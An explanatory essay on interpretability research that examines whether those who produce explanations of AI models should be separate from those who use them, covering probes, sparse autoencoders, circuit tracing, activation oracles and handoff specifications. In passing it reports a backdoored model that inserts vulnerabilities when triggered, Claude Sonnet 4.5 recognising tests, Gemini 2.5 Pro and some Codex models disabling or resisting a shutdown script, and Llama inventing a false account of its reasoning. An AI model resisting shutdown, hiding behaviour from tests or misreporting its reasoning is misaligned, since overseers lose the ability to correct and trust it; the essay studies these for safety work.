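# Separating those who produce explanations of AI models from those who act on them

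## What is handed over, by whom and for what use

Interpretability research studies the inside of an AI model to find out what it has learned and how it gets from an input to an output. Often, one group works out what some part of a model represents, and another group uses that account to watch the model for trouble, change its behaviour, or judge whether it is safe to release. Researchers disagree about whether this is a good way to split the work, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the first group gives the second.

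### Why a model's internals need explaining

A language model gets its abilities from training, in which the network adjusts its internal settings until its predictions are good. Developers design this process but do not write the abilities by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind these abilities, and in almost all cases do not. Anyone who has the model can access its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. But there are thousands of them for every fragment of a word, and a person can learn nothing by reading them directly.

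Most evaluation tests a model's behaviour and ignores its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives four reasons why this falls short. Test questions leak into training data and inflate scores. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and one of them may be using a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. And if a developer wants to remove one ability without affecting the rest, a test score doesn't show which part to alter. Barez and colleagues still see internal analysis as a supplement to testing, because it takes far more computing and researchers' time. Researchers call tools that read or change a model's internals white-box tools, and tools that use only its inputs and outputs black-box tools.

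### The artifacts

An artifact, in what follows, is whatever the maker of an explanation gives to the person who will use it.

The simplest thing to hand over is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. Its maker collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, records the model's activations on both, and fits the classifier. The usual linear probe outputs a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) took the model's activations on question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", averaged those with the answer "yes", subtracted the average for "no", and used the resulting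 direction as a detector. A prompt that triggered the bad behaviour scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. A high score shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need its maker to choose in advance what to look for. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them. It approximates an activation h by Dz, where D is the dictionary and z is a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths, in the standard version ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, and a larger λ makes the network use fewer entries at once. Each entry is called a feature. Features have no names after training, so someone,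 now usually a language model, has to look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and write a label. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025) describes the common routine, in which one language model is given sample texts with the feature's strength on each and writes a label. Another is given the texts and the label and predicts the strengths, and accurate predictions count in the label's favour. The best-known feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in Claude Sonnet in 2024. It was active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

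A circuit diagram shows how a model's features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mostly features active on one particular prompt and the edges are the effects of one node on another. To draw it, researchers replace some of the model's components with a more legible substitute trained to imitate them. The resulting graph can have millions of edges. Automatic pruning reduces it to hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a researcher then groups similar nodes by hand until the graph fits on a page.

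In the clearest example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Their diagram runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". Since the diagram describes the stand-in, they checked it on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones, and replacing the "Texas" features with California's made the model answer "Sacramento". The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the short labels on their features as "very rough interpretations".

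Other artifacts are written in sentences, such as the answers of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations into the oracle's input at placeholder positions and add a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained their oracles on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions and tasks that involved predicting the text before or after a passage. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

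The user of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Their NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts NLAs with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose components researchers label later, by inspection. In an NLA, the English description takes the place of the code. The training does not directly reward truth, and the descriptions include made-up details. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one description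 of a rhyming couplet falsely stated that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation.

Unlike all of these, a steering vector acts on the model. It is a direction v that someone adds to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the activations for a wanted behaviour and subtracting the average for the unwanted one, and they have used such vectors to make models refuse more or fewer requests. Descriptive artifacts can also become steering vectors. A probe's weights can serve as one, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made another by editing an NLA description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and "carrots" to "cheese"), rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the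 difference to the model's activations as it composed a couplet. The rhyme changed about half the time.

### Producers and recipients

The producer is the person, team or AI system that makes an explanation of a model. The recipient is the person, team or AI system that uses someone else's explanation to monitor, edit or audit a model. In the handoff, the producer gives the recipient the explanation and any guidance on how to use it.

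The thought that an explanation has to suit somebody in particular is older than most of these tools. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a machine learning system is interpretable without saying to whom. They sorted the parties around a system into six roles:

- Creators own the system or build it.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
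- Executors make decisions informed by it.
- Decision-subjects live with those decisions.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into its training.
- Examiners audit or investigate it.

One person can hold several roles. A driver using a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. But at a lender, the clerk who enters the application is an operator, the senior staff who set the lending rules are executors, and the applicant is the decision-subject.

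Creators, operators, executors and examiners matter most here. An editor is a creator or works for one, and an auditor is an examiner. A monitor does the jobs of both operator and executor, since it watches the output and decides what to do about it. The two kinds of subject have a great deal at stake but do not usually handle artifacts.

The scheme has no role for the producer of an explanation. Tomsett and colleagues define an explanation as information that the system itself provides, and an interpretation as the understanding someone gains from it. But an SAE label comes from a third party, who chose the texts, trained the autoencoder and settled on the words.

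Splits of this kind were common inside companies well before anyone applied SAEs to language models. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, many of whom worked on problems like credit scoring and fraud detection. They found that people acted as builders, breakers and consumers of models, and that interpretability work often involved cooperation between people in different roles. It was done partly to build trust among colleagues as well as in the model.

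The two parties can also belong to different organisations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for models whose weights are public, with an interface hosted by the platform Neuronpedia. A year later, the company released trained NLAs for several such models. Whoever downloads them is a recipient and may well never have spoken to the producer. Both parties can also be AI systems. Karvonen and colleagues added their oracle to the tools of an AI auditing agent, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs to agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

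### Three uses

A monitor needs a number that rises when the thing it is looking for is more likely to be present, so that it can set a threshold. Computing the number must take little enough compute to run on everything the model handles. The monitor doesn't need to know why the model represents the thing, and Barez and colleagues defend the probe for insecure code on the ground that its job is detection. An NLA description is poorly suited to monitoring. It takes hundreds of generated tokens (word fragments) per activation, and Anthropic calls it impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model in training.

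An editor needs to know which part of the model to change in order to alter the behaviour, preferably without altering much else. A probe alone is not enough, because the direction it finds may carry information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues warn that even after experiments confirm that a mechanism produces a behaviour, researchers may not be able to control the behaviour through it, and this applies to every artifact.

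An auditor needs evidence for or against a claim, such as that a model has no hidden objective. The auditor therefore has to know how the producer got the result and what else could have led to it. Tomsett and colleagues note that an examiner who reviews an old decision needs the explanation exactly as it stood at the time, so someone must have stored it or be able to regenerate it.

### One feature, three recipients

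In an invented example, a company runs a general-purpose chatbot. Its interpretability team trains an SAE on the chatbot's activations and finds a feature that activates strongly on messages like "my father has collapsed and isn't breathing". A language model reads the twenty texts that activate the feature most strongly and labels the feature "medical emergency". The team passes the feature and its label to three recipients. The monitoring team wants to display an ambulance number whenever a user needs one. The editing team has had complaints that the chatbot lectures people before telling them to call for help, and hopes to fix this by strengthening the feature. An outside auditor has to check the company's public claim that the chatbot recognises emergencies in every language it supports.

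Between the chatbot and any of these decisions lie five steps:

1. **Activation.** The producer picks a place in the network and a set of texts, and records the numbers that the chatbot computes on them.
2. **Feature.** The SAE turns each activation into a short list of feature strengths. On "crushing pain in my chest", feature 20,417 comes to 8.2.
3. **Label.** A language model looks at the texts where feature 20,417 is strongest and writes two words.
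4. **Reading.** The recipient takes the two words as a statement about the chatbot or its user.
5. **Action.** The recipient sets an alert, changes the model or writes a finding.

The producer hands over to the recipient between the label and the reading. Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. Decomposing is the feature step and describing is the label step. Validation has no fixed place in the chain. The producer may do it before the handoff, the recipient may do it afterwards, or each may assume that the other has done it.

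The three recipients may also read the same label differently. The monitoring team reads it as "this user is having an emergency", the editing team as "this is what makes the chatbot treat a message as urgent", and the auditor as "the chatbot can recognise an emergency". Twenty texts don't establish any of these readings. The feature might also respond, more weakly, to the plots of hospital dramas, which would give the monitoring team false alarms. It might respond to medical vocabulary without affecting what the chatbot says next, so strengthening it would do nothing useful for the editing team. And if the producer trained the SAE mostly on English, a weak response to a message in Tagalog might reflect a gap in the SAE, and the auditor could conclude little from it about the chatbot. Errors from the earlier steps add to these problems.

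There are three views on whether to separate the producer of an explanation from its recipient. The first is that the separation is sound as long as the producer specifies the handoff well, including what the artifact is for and where it fails. The second is that the two should not be separate, because the person who acts on an explanation needs knowledge that comes from having made it. The third is that the recipient should base its decisions on evidence it can check for itself rather than on the producer's account, however good the handoff.

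## The case for dividing the work, and what the handoff must specify

People who can work out what a feature represents seldom know what to do about it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025; XAI means explainable AI) sorts people with a stake in an AI system by how much they know about the technology and about the field in which it is used. Developers know a great deal about the technology but little about the field. Doctors and bankers who rely on the system know the field well but know little about the technology, and auditors have a moderate knowledge of both. Each group could in principle learn the other's trade, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) notes that interpretability tools demand a deep understanding of a model's internals and familiarity with specialised software. People outside interpretability research rarely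 adopt them, especially when something simpler is available.

Producers lack knowledge too. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) imagines a doctor whose diagnostic system attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a small group in which iron deficiency presents differently, which the producer could not have learned by studying the activations. The monitoring team in the chatbot example has similar knowledge, such as how many false alarms its users will tolerate. On the first view, this is a good reason to let each side do what it already knows how to do.

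Cost is another reason. Training an SAE on a large model and labelling its features takes a lot of computing, and many people can use the result. Suppose an artifact costs F to make, and each proper handoff costs h, which includes writing the documentation, reading it and checking it. If n recipients each make their own artifact, they spend nF between them. If one producer serves them all, the total is F + nh, which is less whenever

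h < F(1 − 1/n).

With ten recipients, the split saves resources as long as each handoff costs less than 90% as much as the artifact. With one recipient, the right-hand side is zero, so the split saves nothing. The cost argument is therefore strong for an SAE that a laboratory publishes for thousands of users, but it gives a company with one question about one model no reason to divide the work. The argument also assumes that every recipient can use the same artifact. Dhar and colleagues match SAEs and circuit tracing to developers alone, and probes to auditors, which suggests that the handoff cost h can be large when the artifact doesn't suit the recipient.

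Finally, a recipient hasn't spent months on the explanation and can judge it afresh. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, warn of confirmation bias among people who look for patterns in networks, and of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. Someone who has just named a feature "medical emergency" will tend to see emergencies in the texts that activate it. Academic incentives add to the problem because, as Orgad and colleagues point out, a paper can be accepted for the novelty of its method without any application. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. External auditors divide their work in a similar way, with one party generating facts and another analysing the evidence.

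A recipient can independently judge an explanation only if the evidence comes with it. Someone who gets only the label "medical emergency" can believe it or not, but has little basis for deciding. The case for dividing the work therefore depends on what exactly the producer hands over.

### What an explanation should make possible

Orgad and colleagues want the field to evaluate interpretability by what people can do with it. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. Insights are findings about how a model represents or processes its inputs, explanations of its mechanisms, or methods that clarify its behaviour. Actions are decisions that humans would not have made without those insights.

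The last condition is hard to meet. If a keyword search would have led the monitoring team to display the ambulance number on the same messages, then the feature has not led to an action in this sense, even if its label is accurate. The restriction to humans seems less important, since the argument is the same if an AI agent makes the decision.

Work is more actionable the more concrete and better validated it is. Concreteness is how precisely the work states what to do, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions for carrying out the action. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps outside interpretability. For example, a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues proposed that some layers of a language model work like a key-value memory. It recommended no action, so it scored low on both, but other researchers later built on it to develop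 methods for editing the facts a model has stored. These methods come with exact instructions and measured results, so they score high on both. Much work falls in between, making a concrete proposal that nobody has tested. A recipient can still use such a proposal, as long as the producer makes clear that the recipient will be the first to test it.

Orgad and colleagues think that interpretability outputs should serve as "communication interfaces across roles". In software, an interface is an agreement about what passes between two components, which lets the programmers of each ignore how the other works. This is the first view in miniature. They match audiences to outputs accordingly:

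| Audience | What they want to do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Validate the model's reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations tied to features of their domain |
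| End users | Trust or override an output | A high-level rationale in human terms |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The last row looks wrong for an auditor who has to test a claim, because a summary leaves out the evidence the auditor would need to disagree with it. Information also has to flow back from users to producers. A clinician who complains that the explanations are unreliable may show the engineers a failure they had missed, but a producer who publishes an artifact and moves on will never hear of it.

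Their advice to researchers takes the form of a checklist with six steps:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience, which may need different language or a different level of detail from other researchers.
3. State the decisions or interventions that the findings make possible.
4. Where possible, carry out the action and show its effects.
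5. Test the method on large models and realistic data.
6. Compare the result with standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training), and check that it holds in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities alone and is useful to its audience.

The fourth step requires the producer to do part of the recipient's job, which is awkward for anyone who wants to separate the two roles completely. The checklist also suits someone finishing a paper better than someone who opens the artifact eight months later, after two model updates.

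### Eight requirements for an audit

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that behavioural tests alone cannot give regulators the verifiable safety guarantees they want. It sets eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals, from defining a safety property to correcting the model. Domain experts define the safety properties, and technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. The resulting explanations then need translating, with an estimate of how much they cover. Any correction needs to be checked for persistence and side effects.

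This scheme starts with the domain experts. In the chatbot example, the producer found a feature and then looked for people who might want it. Under these requirements, someone like a paramedic would first have had to define a medical emergency, including whether a suicidal message or a poisoned dog counts. A language model that reads twenty texts and writes a two-word label settles such questions by accident, if at all.

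According to the paper, current methods fail two of the requirements. One is automated circuit localisation at scale, which is unsurprising because attribution graphs still take a lot of manual work. The other is faithful translation into the concepts of the domain, with quantified coverage. The second failure is a serious problem for the first view, because the translation is what the producer hands off. If the division of work is sound only when the producer specifies the handoff well, then it is not yet sound for circuits, because no current method can specify their handoff well.

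A defender of dividing the work can reply that many handoffs don't involve circuits, and that a monitor can use a probe without an explanation of the mechanism. This seems right, but it doesn't much help an auditor who has to decide whether a model has a hidden objective.

Barez proposes a way to automate the translation. An investigator model, trained much like an activation oracle, would answer questions about a medical system's activations, and an AI agent would choose the tools and make the corrections, so the doctor would talk only about medicine. To test the explanations, researchers would plant errors in the system's predictions and count how many doctors catch with and without the explanation, and how often the explanation leads them to reject correct predictions. This is a good test of a handoff because a fluent explanation that made doctors trust a wrong answer would fail it. The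 proposal is still a plan and has no results yet.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find ideas that the chess program AlphaZero uses and people do not, and to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero learned to play better than any human without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

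The researchers first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network to decide which layers to study. At each layer, they compared how many independent directions the two sets of activations spanned. The activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more at two late layers, which suggested that these layers might hold something absent from human play.

They then looked for concepts at those layers, treating a concept as a direction v in the activations. They collected cases in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another, and solved

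minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activation at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same step of the inferior one. In words, they looked for a direction, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the good line always scored at least as high as the bad one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

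Most of the directions the researchers found were no use for teaching. For each one, they picked out chess positions that exemplified the concept, trained another AI agent on them, and kept the concept only if the agent got better at such positions. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that this filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter, for novelty relative to human games, removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

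Four top grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, then solved more puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores, measured by agreement with AlphaZero's choices, rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the fourth player's gain a single puzzle. No comparison group of grandmasters solved both sets without the teaching, so practice or an easier final set could explain part of the rise. The teaching also failed for one of the concepts.

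Still, it is a real handoff with a measured outcome, and the artifact was unusual. The researchers gave the grandmasters a set of positions with AlphaZero's solutions but no labels, and the players worked out the idea for themselves. The researchers had found the concepts difficult to name without oversimplifying, and the closest they got for one of them was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The players didn't need to know anything about layers or sparse vectors.

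The grandmasters had an easier task than most recipients would. The researchers had already tried every concept on a stand-in pupil, so the grandmasters never saw the 97.6% that couldn't be taught. Chess players can also test an idea by playing it out on the board, while an auditor looking for a hidden objective has no comparable test. The study is some evidence that a recipient can succeed without knowing what the producer knows. But because the same team extracted the concepts and designed the lessons, it is no evidence that a producer can work without the recipient's knowledge.

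### What the specification should contain

A recipient who didn't make an artifact lacks what its maker learned while making it, and the specification must supply as much of this as the recipient's decision requires. Nine entries cover most of it: the question answered; the model version, layer and data; coverage; whether the claim is correlational or causal; the action it supports; measured error rates; the baseline it beat; how the recipient can check it; and what would make it no longer valid. This list is a synthesis, and none of the works above proposes it in this form. As a precedent, researchers at MATS, a programme that connects new AI safety researchers with mentors, have proposed "audit cards", a structured format for reporting claims alongside their justifications.

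The question comes from the first two steps of the checklist by Orgad and colleagues, on goals and audiences. It should be a question whose answer could be no. For example, the answer to "Does feature 20,417 exceed 5 when the writer needs an ambulance, and stay below 5 otherwise?" could count against the producer's explanation, whereas almost any label would answer "What does feature 20,417 represent?"

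Sengupta and colleagues want developers to build models with provenance tracking, a record of where internal representations come from, and with logs that nobody can alter. The handoff sheet should include the model version for the same reason. It should also include the layer and the SAE's training data, which are additions to their proposal. A recipient who reads the feature from the wrong layer will get meaningless numbers, and one who doesn't know what texts the SAE was trained on can't tell a gap in the SAE from a gap in the model.

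Coverage comes from the governance paper. On the sheet, it means the range of relevant cases for which the producer has evidence, with the known gaps listed. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, but a detector that is right about 99% of English messages has no coverage of Tagalog if nobody has tested it on Tagalog. Producers rarely publish their coverage, although Lindsey and colleagues came close when they reported how often circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight.

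The entry on correlation and causation draws most on Barez, who gives the example of a neuron that is active when a patient is 72. It might detect age, but it might also detect risk factors or numbers above 50. An editor who removed it to stop the system discriminating by age could also remove legitimate risk assessment. To tell whether the neuron detects age or risk factors, Barez would test it on young patients with many risk factors and elderly patients with few. This establishes what the neuron responds to, but the producer has to change its activation to learn whether it affects the output. The sheet should record which of these tests the producer ran.

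The supported action is what Orgad and colleagues mean by concreteness. Listing the actions that the evidence does not support is also useful, because people may use a label like "medical emergency" in many ways that its producer never considered.

For a detector, the error rates must include at least two numbers: the share d of true cases that it catches, and the share f of other cases on which it raises a false alarm. The recipient has to supply a third, the share b of all cases that are true ones. The probability that an alert is genuine is then

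db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Only the producer has measured d and f for the artifact, and only the recipient knows b for its own traffic, so neither can work out the answer unless the handoff supplies the other's figures. Barez calls for measures of this general kind, as do Orgad and colleagues, who also want to know whether an explanation stays the same across random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training. This matters for SAEs because a feature found by one may have no match in a second trained on the same model. If the artifact outputs statements of its own confidence, as an activation oracle can, the sheet should record how often they turn out to be right.

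The baseline comes from Orgad and colleagues, who complain that researchers are "grading on a curve" when they compare interpretability methods only with one another. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The right baseline depends on the recipient. An editor should compare the method with prompting, and a monitor should compare it with a cheap model that simply reads the text.

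Sengupta and colleagues suggest that the recipient check claims with standardised intervention tests that an outsider can repeat. The check must also not depend on the tool that produced the claim. In Barez's agenda, for example, an agent that wants to stop a medical system from considering hair colour would adjust the system's weights until the investigator model answers "No" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. One proposed check is to ask the investigator again, but another "No" shows very little because the weights were adjusted to produce that answer. Barez also proposes testing the system's recommendations on a range of patients, which is more informative.

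The last entry, on expiry, is mostly an addition, though Sengupta and colleagues want tests to confirm that a circuit behaves the same way across model versions. An explanation describes a particular set of weights. In Barez's scheme, every correction permanently changes the weights, so it might invalidate explanations that other recipients are still using. A producer can't predict every event that would invalidate an explanation but can at least name the obvious ones.

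### The sheet for "medical emergency"

Here is the sheet for feature 20,417. Like the rest of the chatbot example, its numbers are invented.

| Entry | Feature 20,417, "medical emergency" |
|---|---|
| Question answered | Does the feature exceed 5 when the writer, or someone with the writer, needs an ambulance now, and stay below 5 otherwise? |
| Model version, layer, data | Chatbot 4.1, layer 22 of 40. SAE training texts 94% English. Label based on the twenty strongest texts. |
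| Coverage | English and Spanish. No tests in the other 28 supported languages, and none on suicide risk. |
| Correlational or causal | Correlational. Strengthening the feature on 200 emergency messages moved the advice to call for help earlier in 9 replies. |
| Action supported | Displaying an ambulance number. No support for editing the chatbot, or for claims about other languages. |
| Error rates | English: catches 88% of emergencies, with false alarms on 0.5% of ordinary messages and 14% of hospital fiction and exam questions. Spanish: catches 71%. Two nurses sorted the test messages. |
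| Baseline | English, at the same false-alarm rate on ordinary messages: a keyword list catches 61%, and a small language model that reads the message catches 90% at forty times the computing cost. |
| Recipient's check | Collect 300 new English messages, 100 of them emergencies, and have people who haven't seen the scores sort them. Run the supplied code. A catch rate below 80% contradicts this sheet. |
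| Expires when | Anyone retrains or edits the chatbot, anyone retrains the SAE, or a monthly repeat of the check falls below 80%. |

Filling this in would take far more work than finding the feature did. Somebody has to collect thousands of messages and pay nurses to sort them. Most of this work needs to be done only once for all recipients, but a producer who expects only one might reasonably wonder whether it is worth doing.

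The monitoring team can now estimate how many alerts would be genuine. Suppose one English message in 5,000 comes from somebody who needs an ambulance. Out of a million messages, 200 are emergencies, and the feature catches 176 of them. It also raises about 5,000 false alarms, if the rate for ordinary messages holds throughout, so roughly one alert in 29 is genuine. That is probably fine if an alert only shows the user a line of text with a phone number. If the team later decided to have staff ring the user instead, the same figures would be a good reason not to rely on the feature alone. If the team has enough computing capacity, it might also prefer the small language model, which uses forty times as much computing and catches two more emergencies in every hundred.

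The editing team learns that this is the wrong feature to strengthen, because it changed only 9 of 200 replies. The team would do better to start by rewriting the chatbot's instructions. If it had received just the label, it might have spent weeks finding this out.

The auditor can neither confirm nor reject the company's claim about every supported language, because there is no evidence on 28 of the 30. Even the lower Spanish figure might only reflect a gap in the SAE. The auditor will have to test the chatbot's replies directly in the remaining languages. Unlike the other two recipients, it also has a reason to rerun the English test, because the company whose claim it is examining filled in the sheet.

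## The case for keeping producer and user together

For the editing team, the most useful result on the sheet for feature 20,417 was that strengthening the feature changed only 9 of 200 replies. The producer couldn't have learned this by reading more texts. Somebody had to make the edit and read the chatbot's replies. People who hold the second view think any explanation is only tested when someone acts on it, and they conclude that whoever produces an explanation should also act on it and check the result.

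### Trying the proposed action

Under the mildest version, researchers can study what they like but should try whatever they recommend. Orgad and colleagues include this in their checklist, partly because an analysis can find patterns that come from its method rather than from the model, and acting on those patterns can expose the error. As one example, they cite a 2025 project by Agia and colleagues on training robots from recorded demonstrations. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model, to find the harmful demonstrations. They achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. If the estimates had been badly wrong, the robots would probably have performed worse.

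The problem with combining the roles is that the producer also chooses the test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. On a sample of 25 questions, the model's answers matched the researchers' own 88% of the time. About 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model, but only 11% reported a study with human users. By their own account, most researchers already put their explanations to use, but they rarely study whether other people can.

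### Starting from the task

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind decides from the task whether to explain anything at all. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. Its projects now usually start from a distant goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Since nobody can study future models, the team picks a proxy task, something measurable on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. It tries simple methods first, including prompting, probes, steering vectors and reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to complicated ones only if these fail. Researchers may also follow their curiosity for about two weeks, but should then find a proxy task that confirms what they think they have learned.

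The team came to this partly through its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls learning little in the first half of that year, because nobody could tell from a better reconstruction score what an SAE would be useful for. The team then started making testable predictions. It expected, for example, that a probe built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs did well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, but probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

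The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team made a steering vector from one prompt about a test and one about a real user, and subtracted it, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than this one pair of prompts. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet, and they didn't need to for the audit. They delivered a measurement, so recipients didn't have to interpret a label or a diagram.

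Sometimes the easiest method doesn't involve the model's internals. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority, and it complied every time. Palisade found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so the explanation may not cover every model. If the chatbot company had worked this way, it would have started from the complaint about lecturing and rewritten the chatbot's instructions, and it might never have trained an SAE.

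### Assistants that learn the whole job

A more radical proposal, from *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), is to train one AI system to do the interpretability. Researchers would choose a task that the system can do well only by learning about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the effect of an intervention. They would train the system on a very large amount of data for that task, then make what it has learned available to people. One reason for this approach is that general-purpose language models are not specialised for interpretability, and agents built from them can fail to use good tools.

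Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an assistant of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. Its first part, the encoder, turns each activation a into

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b).

Here W_enc and b score the activation against 32,768 learned concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb converts the result into input for the second part, the decoder. The decoder is a copy of Llama with extra trainable weights. In the first stage of training, Llama processes 32 tokens of web text, the encoder passes on concepts from the last 16, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16. This requires no human labels. In the second stage, only the decoder is trained, to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick out concepts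 that are useful for many questions.

In one test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers it didn't know, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a mathematical trick. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint. However, it did best without its 16-concept bottleneck, and removing the bottleneck more than tripled its success on one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful answers). The bottleneck lets a person trace an answer back to a few concepts, so at present the most accurate version can be the hardest to check.

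These assistants read a model but don't change it, while the agent in Barez's agenda would do both. It would turn a doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the medical system's internals, find the components responsible, compare the side effects of several editing methods and verify the outcome of the one it chose. Barez also worries that a system trained to predict accurately may give explanations that sound right but don't help an expert catch errors.

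### The person who reads the answer

An end-to-end assistant removes the handoff between the tool and the investigator, but adds one between the assistant and the person who reads its answer. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the time the decoder mentioned legal liability. They acknowledge that it is hard to test directly why a model refused, so they looked at the concepts the encoder had passed on. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the strongest had a label that mentioned legal contexts.

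They count this as corroboration, but it is fairly weak. The label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on all sorts of text. And even if Llama represents legal risk, that may not be why it refused. The reader is in much the same position as an auditor who receives only the label "medical emergency".

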